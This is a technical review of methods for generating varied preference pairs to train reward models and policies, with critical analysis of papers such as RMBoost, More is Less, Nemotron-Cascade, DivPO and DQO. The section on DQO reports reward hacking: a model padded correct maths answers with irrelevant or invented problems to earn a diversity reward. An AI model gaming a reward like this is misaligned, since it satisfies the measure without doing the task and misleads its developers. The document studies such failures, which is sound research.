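Asking for a list of answers in a single call works less well when the answers are long, since the model has to write several complete solutions in one output. Gurung and colleagues therefore separate choosing an approach from carrying it out. In the first call, the model lists several ways to tackle the problem. Each approach goes into its own call as a hidden instruction, and the model writes a full response as if it had thought of the approach itself. The software discards any response that refers openly to the instruction and stores the rest with only the original prompt.

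They tried two ways of listing approaches. One applies Verbalized Sampling to the approaches instead of the answers. The other, called GROOT, has the model draw a decision tree of choices, such as which algorithm and then which data structure to use, and select different paths from the root to the leaves. Unlike items in a plain list, which may be the same in substance, any two of these paths must differ in at least one decision.

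With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833 hard programming problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42. Gurung and colleagues estimate that independent sampling at T = 1.5 would need about 26 samples to match GROOT. They scaled down from the 379 problems that independent sampling solved with 64 samples, which assumes that every sample solves the same number of new problems. But early samples solve more new problems than later ones, as the coverage formula implies, and four samples at T = 1.5 had already solved 60. A straight line between these two results reaches 155 at about 22 samples, so the true number is probably below that.

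They then fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on its own responses and measured the percentage of hard problems from two other programming benchmarks that it solved at least once in 64 attempts. The model scored 5.2% before fine-tuning, and the same after fine-tuning on correct responses from four ordinary samples per problem. Using 64 samples per problem at T = 1.5 raised the score to 7.9%. With four samples per problem, the score was 15.5% using GROOT and 17.5% using listed approaches.

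More correct answers in the training data can't explain the whole gain, because training on only the incorrect responses still gave 12.8 with GROOT and 14.8 with listed approaches. For Qwen3 4B, varying the responses also helped more than using a larger generator. In a comparison with a longer output limit, ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter model gave 13.4, while Qwen3 4B's own varied responses gave 20.1 and 22.8. A second small model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, did benefit substantially when the larger model wrote the varied responses.

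The study covers ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on hard problems, so it shows that varied approaches can improve a policy but provides no evidence about reward models. Its fine-tuning also teaches the policy to imitate incorrect responses, perhaps because a failed program can still contain a promising idea. Reward-model training would normally use incorrect responses as the rejected ones in pairs, where a wider range of failed approaches could help the model recognise more kinds of failure, provided the labels are accurate.

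The method needs one extra planning call per problem, which Gurung and colleagues do not count in their sampling budgets. Generating four responses therefore takes five calls. Increasing the number of responses per problem made little further difference to the trained models with either ordinary or varied sampling.

### Prompts that decide which response is better

With all the prompts so far, a judge still has to label the responses. A developer can also ask the model to make one response better than the other, which provides both the difference and the label.

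RLCD (Yang and colleagues, 2023) prompts a model twice, once for a good response, such as a helpful one, and once for a bad response. It labels the first response the winner and the second the loser, without using a judge. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RMBoost* that such prompts usually concern a single quality, which limits how the responses can differ.

RMBoost makes the second response depend on the first. The model writes one response, and the software decides whether the second should be better or worse. The model then receives the first response, the software's decision, and a list of aspects such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. It picks a few of these aspects and writes a second response that is better or worse on them. For instance, given a summary of a Reddit post, it might write a second summary that leaves out a main point and gets a detail wrong.

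Shen and colleagues trained reward models, unlike the Community Alignment and Verbalized Sampling studies. They generated pairs with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, trained several smaller models on them, and measured how often each reward model agreed with the labels in existing preference datasets. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Gemini Nano-1, first with generated pairs alone and then with generated and original pairs together.

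| Method | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge labels two samples | 56.3 / 61.3 | 62.9 / 76.2 | 68.8 / 73.8 |
| Best and worst of a pool | 59.4 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 88.3 | 70.3 / 75.0 |
| RLCD | 60.2 / 64.1 | 73.4 / 88.7 | 70.7 / 76.6 |
| RMBoost | 61.3 / 68.0 | 74.6 / 90.2 | 71.5 / 77.3 |

Training on the original pairs alone gave 63.7, 79.7 and 74.6 per cent, so the generated pairs helped when added to the original ones but were a poor replacement for them. In a pilot on question answering, however, mixing in seven generated pairs for every original one could reduce accuracy.

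RMBoost's advantage over RLCD is less certain than its advantage over judge-labelled samples. With Gemini Nano-2 trained on generated pairs alone, RLCD was slightly ahead on all three datasets. Most of the reported accuracies are exact multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each test used 256 pairs. If so, the standard error at these accuracies is about 3 points, larger than most of the differences between the two methods.

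It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from response diversity. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of aspects with a general request for a good or bad response, accuracy on the three datasets fell by 4.3, 2.0 and 1.6 points. Naming aspects may have made the pairs more varied or the intended label more reliable, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. On question answering, the prompts also contained a human-written reference answer, which a fully self-generated dataset would not have.

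Shen and colleagues explain the gain as a trade between two kinds of error. RMBoost makes fewer labelling mistakes than independent sampling, which relies on a judge to label natural responses, but it distorts which responses appear. They measure this distortion by dividing the probability of the second response under RMBoost's instructions by its probability under the ordinary prompt, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion.

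By this standard, though, adding a rare kind of response always counts as a distortion. If the policy writes such responses once in 10,000 samples and the developer puts them in a tenth of the pairs, the ratio is 1,000. Adding them may still be the right choice, since training can make them common. The ratio is more useful for flagging responses the policy would never write than as a target to bring down to 1.

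The two methods call the model equally often, but RMBoost uses about 30 per cent more tokens than RLCD because its second prompt contains the first response. A judge can optionally compare the two responses in each pair and discard the pair if it disagrees with the intended label. This check removed about a quarter of RMBoost's pairs and fewer than 5 per cent of RLCD's. Skipping it lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points, so a developer with little computing power could leave it out.

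### Introducing a fault into a good response

The most precise way to control how two responses differ is to start with a good response and add one known fault. A developer might change the date of a treaty, delete a necessary step from a proof, or insert an irrelevant paragraph, leaving everything else unchanged. The developer then labels the original as the better response.

In the earlier example, length and accuracy always varied together, along (1, 1), so the reward model could not learn which one mattered. An error that leaves the length unchanged gives a pair that differs only in accuracy, along (0, 1). Such pairs determine the weight on accuracy directly, and combined with the ordinary pairs, they also determine the weight on length. The developer can also choose faults that independent sampling rarely produces.

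Shen and colleagues tested a similar approach. They took responses from existing fine-tuning data as the preferred ones and had the model write a worse version of each, so it didn't have to generate the first response. Compared with standard RMBoost, this raised Gemini Nano-1's accuracy from 68.0 to 68.8 per cent on question answering and from 77.3 to 79.3 on Reddit summaries, but lowered it from 90.2 to 89.5 on UltraFeedback. The worse versions could differ in several aspects at once, so the result does not show the effect of a single fault.

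As with self-judging, the label is only as reliable as the model's knowledge. If the original response gives the wrong date for the treaty, an attempt to introduce an error might correct it, and the correct response would be labeled as worse. This problem doesn't arise with faults that a program can check, such as a broken calculation or a missing required word.

The labels are also more certain than ordinary preferences. A response with a misspelled name and one with a dangerous medical error both lose every time, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps increasing both score differences and contains no information about which fault is worse. Soft labels can limit these increases, and pairs that compare one fault with another can show their relative importance, but both require a further judgment about severity.

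### When the prompt leaves a mark on the response

Responses may contain features that reveal the instructions used to produce them. For example, bad responses might be shorter, contain an abrupt insertion, or use stock phrases that the model associates with being unhelpful. If such a feature appears in every losing response and no winning one, it predicts the label perfectly, and a reward model can learn to detect the feature instead of quality. This is mathematically the same as the (1, 1) problem, with the feature in place of length.

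No one appears to have tested this directly for contrasting prompts, but there are reasons for concern. Shen and colleagues found that winners tended to be longer than losers under both RLCD and RMBoost, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the original data. The reliance on length and formatting that Chen and colleagues describe could arise here too, although they did not study pairs generated with contrasting prompts. However, reward models trained only on generated pairs predicted the labels in the existing datasets better than chance, so they must have learned more than traces of the prompts.

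RMBoost has a partial safeguard because the second response is sometimes the better one, so a mark that every rewritten response carries appears in both winners and losers and doesn't predict the label. However, the instruction to make a response worse can leave different marks from the instruction to improve it. In RLCD, the loser always comes from the same prompt, so any mark that prompt leaves does predict the label. A developer who introduces faults could have the model rewrite the winner too, without adding a fault, so that both responses go through the same process.

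The risk is smaller with the diverse-values prompt and Verbalized Sampling, because the prompt does not determine which response wins. These methods can still produce recognizable phrases, such as the opening "As someone who values productivity". If labellers tend to prefer one kind of response, its usual opening will also predict the label. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset of 233,319 human comparisons, they told the model to avoid such openings and to make each response understandable on its own. Developers should also shuffle the responses before judging, since the model may put its most conventional answer first.

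A developer can check whether the generating prompts have left patterns in the responses that give away the winner by training a small classifier to pick the winner of each pair without seeing the user's prompt. The classifier will do somewhat better than chance on any dataset, since some faults are visible without the prompt. If it does much better on the written-to-order pairs than on independently sampled pairs labeled by a judge, the generating prompts have probably left such patterns. The developer can then read the pairs that the classifier gets right with the most confidence and rewrite the instructions that produced them.

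## Adding responses from other models and sources

Prompting can only bring out answers that the policy can write. If a policy has learned the wrong date for a treaty, asking it for diverse answers may produce several wrong dates, while another model may give the right one. Responses from other sources can therefore add differences that the policy's own responses lack. But some of them will be unlike anything the policy writes now or would write after training, so labels on those are largely wasted.

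Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran into both problems at Anthropic, as they report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained reward models on human comparisons of model-written responses, then tested them on pairs written by Anthropic researchers. One pair contained an honest "I don't know" about US presidential elections and a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The reward models strongly preferred the mistaken explanation, perhaps because they had never trained on human-written responses. This was the worst failure in that test, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

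The opposite problem appeared during reinforcement learning. Nearly all the compared responses came from 52-billion-parameter models, and training was less stable for much smaller policies, probably because their responses differed from those in the comparisons. Policies less than a fiftieth of that size still improved, so a reward model can help a policy even if it wasn't trained on that policy's responses.

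### Several checkpoints of one model

The outside responses most like the policy's own come from checkpoints, saved copies of the same model from other stages of training.

Bai, Jones and colleagues collected their data in rounds. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on the mixture. They worried that RLHF "tends to decrease the policy's entropy", concentrating its probability on fewer responses, which would limit the diversity of the next round's data. As a partial remedy, they deployed several snapshots at once, from different points in reinforcement learning and from different rounds. This was in April 2022, so the problem was known eight months before Constitutional AI. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*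 (2025) later reported that entropy also declined continuously during its training.

Snapshots could help in the earlier example, where an overrated kind of response had grown to 99.9 per cent of the policy's output and only one new pair in 500 compared it with another kind. If each pair instead takes one response from the current policy and one from a checkpoint that wrote the overrated kind 69 per cent of the time, about 31 per cent of pairs will contain that comparison. The developer only needs to store old checkpoints.

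Always pairing an old response with a new one has the same drawback as in self-rewarding loops, because all the changes from training appear together. Drawing both responses at random from all the checkpoints reduces this problem, since some pairs will contain two early responses or two late ones.

Bai, Jones and colleagues tested the data from their rounds but did not test the snapshots separately. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from their early models and another on an equally large mixture. A third of the mixture came from those early models, a third from responses that a reward model had selected from several samples, and a third from the reinforcement-learning policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. The mixture contained better responses as well as more sources, so the result supports collecting data in rounds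 but does not isolate the effect of variety.

Using checkpoints also cannot restore variety that the model lost before the earliest one. In Olmo 3's Think line, for example, every checkpoint after fine-tuning would have only about two-fifths of the base model's variety. Getting more variety would require sampling from the base model itself, but its responses are poor and would mostly be useful as the losing responses in comparisons.

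### Pools of different models

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known dataset built from a pool of models. The pool had 17 models, including GPT-4, Google's Bard, several sizes of Llama 2 and much weaker models such as Alpaca 7B. For each of 63,967 prompts, the researchers drew four models at random and took one response from each. GPT-4 scored the four responses together for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which gave about 340,000 preference pairs.

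They also varied the instructions by giving each model a guiding principle in its system prompt, such as a request to be honest about uncertainty. A person wrote one principle for each of the four qualities, GPT-4 wrote ten more for each, and the software picked one at random for every response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to 30 open-weight models from 12 families, with a random instruction to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty.

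A pool of models is most useful when the policy never writes a certain kind of answer. Suppose three of 17 models give a religious condolence 30 per cent of the time and the other 14 never do. If the policy is one of the 14, its own samples will never include a religious condolence, however many the developer draws. If the developer instead draws sets of four responses, each from a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of the sets will include at least one.

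Pooling responses from several models helps less when the models tend to respond alike. For example, fifteen models from three companies mostly compared time to a river. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that a policy learned more about diverse values from one model prompted for them than from 21 models sampled independently.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback alone. It agreed with human labels in 66.8 per cent of pairs, averaged over four existing datasets, compared with 60.1 per cent for the best earlier open reward model with results on all four. Adding three human-labelled datasets, which covered the same kinds of data as three of the tests, raised the figure to 71.0 per cent. These results show that a reward model can learn human preferences from a pool that GPT-4 labelled, but not how much the pool contributed, because the earlier reward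 model used a smaller base model and different prompts and labels. A direct test would keep the prompts and the judge but take all four responses from one model.

### A pool that made safety worse

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran a closer comparison for policies trained with DPO. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, then trained each one on preference pairs for the same 10,000 prompts while varying the source of the responses. Some pairs came entirely from the model being trained, and others came from pools of six or 11 models. In both cases, a separate reward model picked the best and worst responses to form each pair. In a third group, a response from outside the model was always the winner and the model's own response was always the loser.

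With prompts from UltraFeedback, the source of the responses made almost no difference to the average score on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The 11-model pool and the self-generated pairs gave the same average to two decimal places for all six models. The results in *More is Less* therefore do not support the claim in its abstract that data from several models improves general performance. Scores on individual tests differed more. When GPT-4o wrote every winning response, scores on TruthfulQA were 4 to 11 points higher than with self-generated pairs, but one Mistral model scored 6 points lower on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

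The source of the responses mattered a great deal for prompts about safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the worst rating, with the average over the six models followed by the range.

| Source of winner | Source of loser | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
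| Model being trained | Model being trained | 14 | 1–29 |
| Pool of 11 models | Pool of 11 models | 22 | 4–39 |
| Original dataset, human-labelled | Original dataset, human-labelled | 26 | 4–41 |
| Pool of six similar-sized models | Pool of six similar-sized models | 28 | 3–45 |
| GPT-4o | Model being trained | 54 | 30–66 |
| Larger open model | Model being trained | 55 | 33–69 |
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Model being trained | 57 | 31–69 |

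The difference between the top two rows is less certain than it looks. Self-generated pairs did better for every model, but for three of the six the gap was only 2 or 3 points, and the standard error of a percentage based on 100 answers can be as large as 5 points. Wang, Chen and colleagues also report a cruder measure based on standard refusal phrases. By that measure, the 11-model pool did better than self-generated pairs for five models and tied for the sixth. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, since an answer can be harmless without containing one of those phrases, but because the two measures disagree, it is hard to conclude that a pool is worse in general.

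The bottom three rows are much worse by either measure. But unlike the other rows, they take the winner and loser from different sources, and no judge or reward model checks that the supposed winner is better. If GPT-4o and the model being trained both refuse a harmful request, GPT-4o's refusal is still labeled the winner, so the model learns something about GPT-4o's wording from that pair but nothing about safety.

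### When the reward model learns to recognise the author

The pairs with GPT-4o winners were also very easy to fit, and the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps of DPO. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell winners from losers, and it separated the GPT-4o responses from the others almost perfectly. With self-generated pairs, the two groups overlapped. The safest models came from data where the classifier could partly separate winners from losers.

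They did not train a reward model, but this test bears on reward models more directly than the safety results do. A linear classifier that gives winners high scores and losers low ones is a simple reward model. If one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, a reward model can get every label right just by recognising which model wrote each response. It would also do well on held-out pairs from the same two models. A policy trained against it could then earn a higher score by imitating the winning model's style.

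The safety results may not carry over to reward models. DPO trains the policy on the winning response, so it matters how much that response differs from the policy's own writing. A reward model only scores responses, so an outside response that would be a poor example for a policy to imitate could still make a good training comparison for a reward model, provided the label depends on the response's content.

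Removing obvious differences of style may not be enough to prevent the shortcut. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried three corrections on the pairs with human-preferred winners, where 51 per cent of answers had received the worst rating. That share was 49 per cent when they gave winners and losers the same average length, 53 per cent when they kept only pairs with equally relevant responses, and 60 per cent when they removed formatting marks. None of these features explained what the models had learned from the pairs.

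Several well-known recipes produce such pairs. Wang, Chen and colleagues mention an Intel dataset in which GPT-4 writes every winner and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model writes every loser. Olmo 3 likewise pairs winners from Qwen3 32B with losers from Qwen3 0.6B, and Melikidze and colleagues found that this pairing helped only DPO.

Cui and colleagues anticipated the problem when they chose their pool. They included several sizes of model from the same family, so that a style typical of Llama 2, for example, would appear in both strong and weak responses. This weakens the link between a family's style and quality but does not remove the link between a particular model and quality, because GPT-4's responses will still usually be better than Alpaca's.

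Developers can measure any remaining link between a response's source and its label without training a model. They can calculate how often each source wins, predict that the source with the higher win rate will win each pair, and calculate the percentage of predictions that are correct. This will be 100 per cent if one source always beats the other. If it is close to 50 per cent, knowing the source does little to help predict the label.

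### Bad responses from the stronger model

To break the link between a model's strength and the quality of its responses in the training data, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained their reward model partly on pairs in which the weaker model wrote the good response and the stronger model wrote the bad one. They describe the method in *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, and took the idea from Park and colleagues (2024).

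It is hard to get a strong model to write a bad response that isn't obviously bad. Wang, Lee and colleagues first asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work. They then had a model rewrite the user's prompt into a related but different question whose correct answer would look like a correct answer to the original. For example, a question about when a treaty was signed might become one about when it took effect. The stronger model answered the new question, and its fluent answer became the rejected response to the original question. The weaker model answered the original question, and its answer became the preferred response. A judge checked that the two questions differed, since otherwise the stronger model's answer might be the better one.

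The number of reversed pairs should roughly balance the stronger model's wins and losses. Suppose the stronger model wins 80 of every 100 ordinary pairs. A reward model could match 80 of those labels just by identifying the author and always scoring the stronger model's response higher. Adding 60 pairs in which the stronger model loses brings its record to 80 wins in 160, so authorship alone no longer predicts the label. Adding many more than 60 would teach the reward model to score the stronger model's responses lower.

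Wang, Lee and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the weaker model and DeepSeek-V3-0324, a later version, as the stronger. Their full dataset had about 82,000 pairs, of which about 46,000 came from two public human-labelled datasets. The reward model, built on Qwen2.5 72B, scored 95.2 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two responses. They tested different base models but did not train without the reversed pairs, so their results don't show how much those pairs helped. They found that style influenced the scores of smaller reward models more than those of larger ones, which suggests that the remedy matters most for developers with small reward models.

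The method also supplies only one kind of fault, because every losing response answers the wrong question. The reward model learns that a strong model's fluent answer can fail to address the prompt, but not that it can contain factual errors, such as a wrong date. A developer could cover more faults by inserting errors into the stronger model's responses, or by keeping ordinary pairs in which a reliable judge preferred the weaker model's response.

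### Feedback from people using deployed models

A judge that makes the same factual errors as the policy will mislabel some responses, regardless of their source. Users of a deployed model sometimes recognize these errors, and their next message often shows that they did.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on this kind of feedback. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models, and had a language model classify each follow-up message by what it implied about the previous response. In an initial sample of 10,000, 82 per cent of the follow-ups expressed no clear opinion, 17 per cent were negative and only 1 per cent were positive. To find more positive cases, they counted engaged follow-up questions as mild approval. After dropping the neutral cases, they had about 186,000 responses, each labelled from 1 (explicit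 rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

These are ratings of single responses, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply. The reward model instead estimates the probabilities that a response's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The response's score is 1 plus their sum, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give a score of 2.5.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.7 per cent on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more appealing style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8. On RewardBench it scored 86.0, well below the best conventional model's 95.1. Unlike most of the evidence on outside responses, these results are for reward models.

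User feedback can also be systematically wrong. For example, people complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 labels that were wrong for this reason, about 0.3 per cent of the data. These labels largely determined whether the reward model favoured refusing or complying. Without the correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent on test pairs where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 per cent on pairs where helping was right.

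They also tested whether data from more users improves the reward model. They built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other, and the one with more users gave a more accurate reward model at every size they tried. More users probably bring more varied requests as well as more varied opinions, and the experiment does not separate the two. It also does not vary the responses to a given prompt, because WildChat normally has only one response per prompt.

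The main limitation of user feedback for response diversity is that each rating covers a single response. In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty cancels out. With single ratings, the reward model may learn that hard requests tend to receive complaints, which does not help it choose between two answers. Developers can create pairs by having a model rewrite a response that a user criticised, as earlier researchers did for DPO, but they then need to check that the rewrite fixed the problem.

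### New pairs made from embeddings

Another method adds training pairs without generating any text. Tao, Du and Li (*Limited Preference Data?*, 2025) started with 1,000 labelled pairs and converted each response into an embedding from the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses an embedding to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and added random noise to the compressed version. Each noisy reconstruction served as a new response and kept the original's label. They then trained a small reward model on both the original and new embeddings.

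To test the reward models, Tao and colleagues had each one choose the best of 16 responses and scored the choices with a stronger reward model. The table shows the average scores on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries. "Eightfold" means the method expanded the dataset to eight times its original size.

| Training data | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
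| Original pairs, small reward model | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| Original pairs, fully fine-tuned | 1.49 | 0.69 |
| Eightfold, new text with outside labels, fully fine-tuned | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| Eightfold, new text with self-judged labels | 1.77 | 0.95 |
| Eightfold, new embeddings | 2.20 | 1.48 |

The embedding method performed best on both datasets and took 0.2 hours to generate the Anthropic data, compared with 3.6 hours for text. The table also includes a rare direct result on self-labelling, in which new text helped less when Llama judged its own responses than when a separate reward model labelled them. The test may somewhat favour the separate labeller, because another reward model did the final scoring.

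When Tao and colleagues expanded the Anthropic data fourfold, the score depended on the amount of noise. A moderate amount gave 1.96. A tenth of that noise variance gave 1.63, because the new embeddings were nearly copies, and a hundred times as much gave 1.51. They prove that a new pair keeps most of the original score difference when the noise and the reconstruction error are small. But if the original responses were close in quality, even a little noise can make the inherited label wrong.

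This method is unlikely to add kinds of difference that the original pairs lack. The noise moves a response in many directions but leaves the label unchanged, so the reward model learns only that small movements should not change the winner. In the earlier example, longer responses were always more accurate, so the reward model gave length and accuracy equal weight. Adding equal noise to both features would keep the weights equal, because no label in the new data depends on which feature moved. The gains in the table probably come from smoothing a reward model trained on only 1,000 pairs. Neither a person nor a judge can read the new embeddings, so a developer whose data lacks religious condolences would still need a model or a person to write some.

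## Training the generator to give more varied answers

Prompting and outside sources do not change the generator itself. A generator that writes a religious condolence once in 100 samples will still write one only that often when given an ordinary prompt. Further training can raise that rate, so that independent sampling produces more varied candidates without special instructions.

Developers can build a preference for variety into the training pairs or into the reward. Researchers have tested both approaches on the generator, but none trained a reward model on the more varied responses, so any benefit to reward models is an inference.

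### Pairing a rare good response with a common bad one

*Diverse Preference Optimization* introduces a method of the same name, DivPO for short, which changes how a developer picks pairs for DPO:

1. Sample a pool of responses to the prompt and score each one with an existing reward model.
2. Put every response close to the highest score in a top group and every response close to the lowest in a bottom group. A setting called ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
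3. Take the rarest response in the top group as the winner and the most common response in the bottom group as the loser.
4. Train the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

Suppose a pool for the grief prompt contains these five responses, with invented numbers.

| Response | Score | Share of the model's samples of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| A: secular, suggests talking to a friend | 9 | 60% |
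| B: secular, suggests keeping a journal | 8 | 25% |
| C: religious | 8 | 1% |
| D: a single cliché about time | 5 | 12% |
| E: off-topic text about insurance | 4 | 2% |

The scores span 5 points, so a ρ of 30 per cent allows a margin of 1.5 points. This puts A, B and C in the top group and D and E in the bottom group, and DivPO pairs C with D. The ordinary method pairs the best answer with the worst, A with E, which trains the model to write even more of the answer it already gives 60 per cent of the time. With ρ at 10 per cent, only A and E fall within the margin, so DivPO picks that same pair.

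DivPO can only promote a response that is in the pool. A kind of response with a 1 per cent probability appears in about 5 per cent of pools of five and 63 per cent of pools of 100. DivPO also skips unusual faults such as E, because it always rejects the most common bad response.

The researchers tried three measures of rarity: low probability under the model, uncommon words, and a language-model judge's assessment. They tested each measure by having Llama 3.1 8B list five words for a story with a given title, with 100 lists per title in the training pool. Training with the probability measure raised the number of different words by 35 per cent over the untrained model, compared with 16 per cent for word frequency and 2 per cent for the judge. Quality also rose with all three. Counting words may understate the judge's effect, because the judge could have picked lists that differed in theme.

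### What DivPO gained

In another test, Llama 3.1 8B generated fictional people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before training, it named more than 10 per cent of them Astrid. The table shows the number of different values as a percentage of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. The DivPO results use word frequency to measure rarity. "Fresh pairs" means the model kept generating new pairs during training.

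| Method | Fixed pairs | Fresh pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4 | 8.5 |
| DivPO | 45.0 | 54.1 |

Fresh pairs made DPO's output more uniform and DivPO's more varied. The difference in the last column is 45.6 percentage points, or more than a sixfold increase, though the abstract describes it as 45.6 per cent more diversity. Quality scores hardly changed. The untrained model scored 24.1 for diversity, but fewer than half of its answers were valid, which may have raised its score because a smaller sample tends to contain a higher share of different values.

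Every valid persona received the same quality score in this test, so in most pairs the preferred persona was simply the rarer of two valid ones. Such pairs are a sensible way to train a generator, but their labels don't measure quality. A reward model trained on them would learn to score a persona lower for having a name the generator often uses, such as Astrid. Developers who want reward-model data should therefore sample new responses from the trained generator and have a judge label them.

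The gains on stories were smaller than the abstract suggests. The 74.6 per cent increase in story diversity it reports is DivPO's gain over DPO on the five-word lists, where DivPO's quality score was 6.4 per cent lower. The untrained Llama then wrote a paragraph from each list. With ρ at 30 per cent, the paragraphs from DivPO's lists contained 15 per cent more distinct words than those from DPO's, and their quality score was 2 per cent lower. With ρ at 50 per cent, they contained 30 per cent more distinct words, and their quality score was 7 per cent lower.

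### Selecting pairs of equal length

Deshpande and colleagues found that DivPO's preferred stories were much shorter than its rejected ones. They also changed how the model produces the preferred story. The model writes a story, then rewrites it under instructions to avoid common repetitions. The rewrite becomes the preferred story and the original the rejected one only if the rewrite is more diverse, scores higher for quality, reaches at least the median quality of all the originals, and is within five words of the original's length.

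Deshpande and colleagues kept the 3,000 story pairs with the largest gain in diversity out of 200,000 per model. DPO on those pairs took 100 to 150 minutes on a single GPU. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to invent 100 personas, this training raised the number of different cities from 33 to 42 and the number of different jobs from 41 to 49. DivPO, also trained on 3,000 story pairs, gave 31 cities and 39 jobs. DivPO did much better in its own paper, where the model was trained on the persona task itself, so training for variety on one task may not carry over to another.

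The average quality score for stories rose slightly for Olmo 2 7B but fell from 0.145 to 0.141 for Llama, although the paper's text describes Llama's score as an improvement. Four people, two of whom had worked on the study, compared stories from the new method with stories from DivPO and chose the new method's as more diverse 52 to 73 per cent of the time.

The trained models wrote longer stories than before, even though the responses in each pair had been matched for length. Perhaps this happened because the filters had kept a disproportionate number of long pairs. A developer should measure length again after training.

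### Adding diversity to the objective

DivPO rewards variety indirectly, by choosing pairs. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* proposes DQO, which adds a diversity term to the reinforcement-learning objective. For each prompt, the model writes k responses, and training maximises the average of

Σ r(yᵢ) + α · log det(L) − β · KL

Here r(yᵢ) is a reward model's score for response i, and α sets the weight of diversity. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. L is a k × k matrix of the similarities between every pair of responses, measured with embeddings. For two responses with similarity s, its determinant det(L) is 1 − s², which is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

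One pair of duplicates would make the determinant 0 and its logarithm minus infinity, which would overwhelm the quality scores. DQO avoids this by adding 1 to each diagonal entry of L. It then credits each response with how much the logarithm would fall without it. In the earlier set of three duplicates and one unrelated response, the determinant is 8. It falls to 4 without the unrelated response and to 6 without one of the duplicates. With α at 1, the unrelated response gets log(8/4), or 0.69, and each duplicate gets log(8/6), or 0.29.

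The determinant also keeps the model from scoring well by alternating between two very different answers, which mean distance allows. Asked 100 times for a city to visit, a model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times. With mean distance in the objective, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the answers. With the determinant instead, the model named 11 cities, although the top three still accounted for 86 answers.

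On grade-school maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DQO solved 91.2 per cent of problems at least once in ten attempts, against 87.9 per cent when trained on quality alone. First-attempt accuracy was almost the same, at 76.3 against 76.8 per cent. On general instructions, DQO with α at 1 slightly improved both the quality and variety of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers. Raising α to 2 made the wording much more varied but lowered the average reward from 5.92 to 5.42, below the 5.65 of the model trained on quality alone. DQO's extra calculations added almost nothing to training time.

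### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

DQO failed when the quality reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The model learned to earn the reward by solving the problem, then make its responses look different from one another by adding unrelated text. In one example, it correctly calculated that Gretchen had 110 coins, then began a multiple-choice question about powers of 5.

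The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that off-topic text would get a lower reward. The model then added text that resembled the prompt. For example, after correctly adding up Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The problem disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response, so the main experiments used one. But a developer who is collecting data for a first reward model may not have a suitable one. If the developer uses an existing reward model or a judge instead, the generator can vary its responses in undesirable ways that this scorer fails to penalize.

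### Diversity rewards that depend on quality

DQO adds its diversity term to the quality scores, so a bad response can still earn credit for being different. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the two instead, so a response with no quality reward gains nothing from being different. Its method, DARLING, uses a classifier to decide which responses mean the same thing, then measures a response's diversity as the share of the other responses that differ from it. If two jokes in a group of four rely on the same pun, each keeps two-thirds of its quality reward, while the other jokes keep all of theirs.

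Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real users. The table shows the number of different answers out of ten on NoveltyBench and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Different answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

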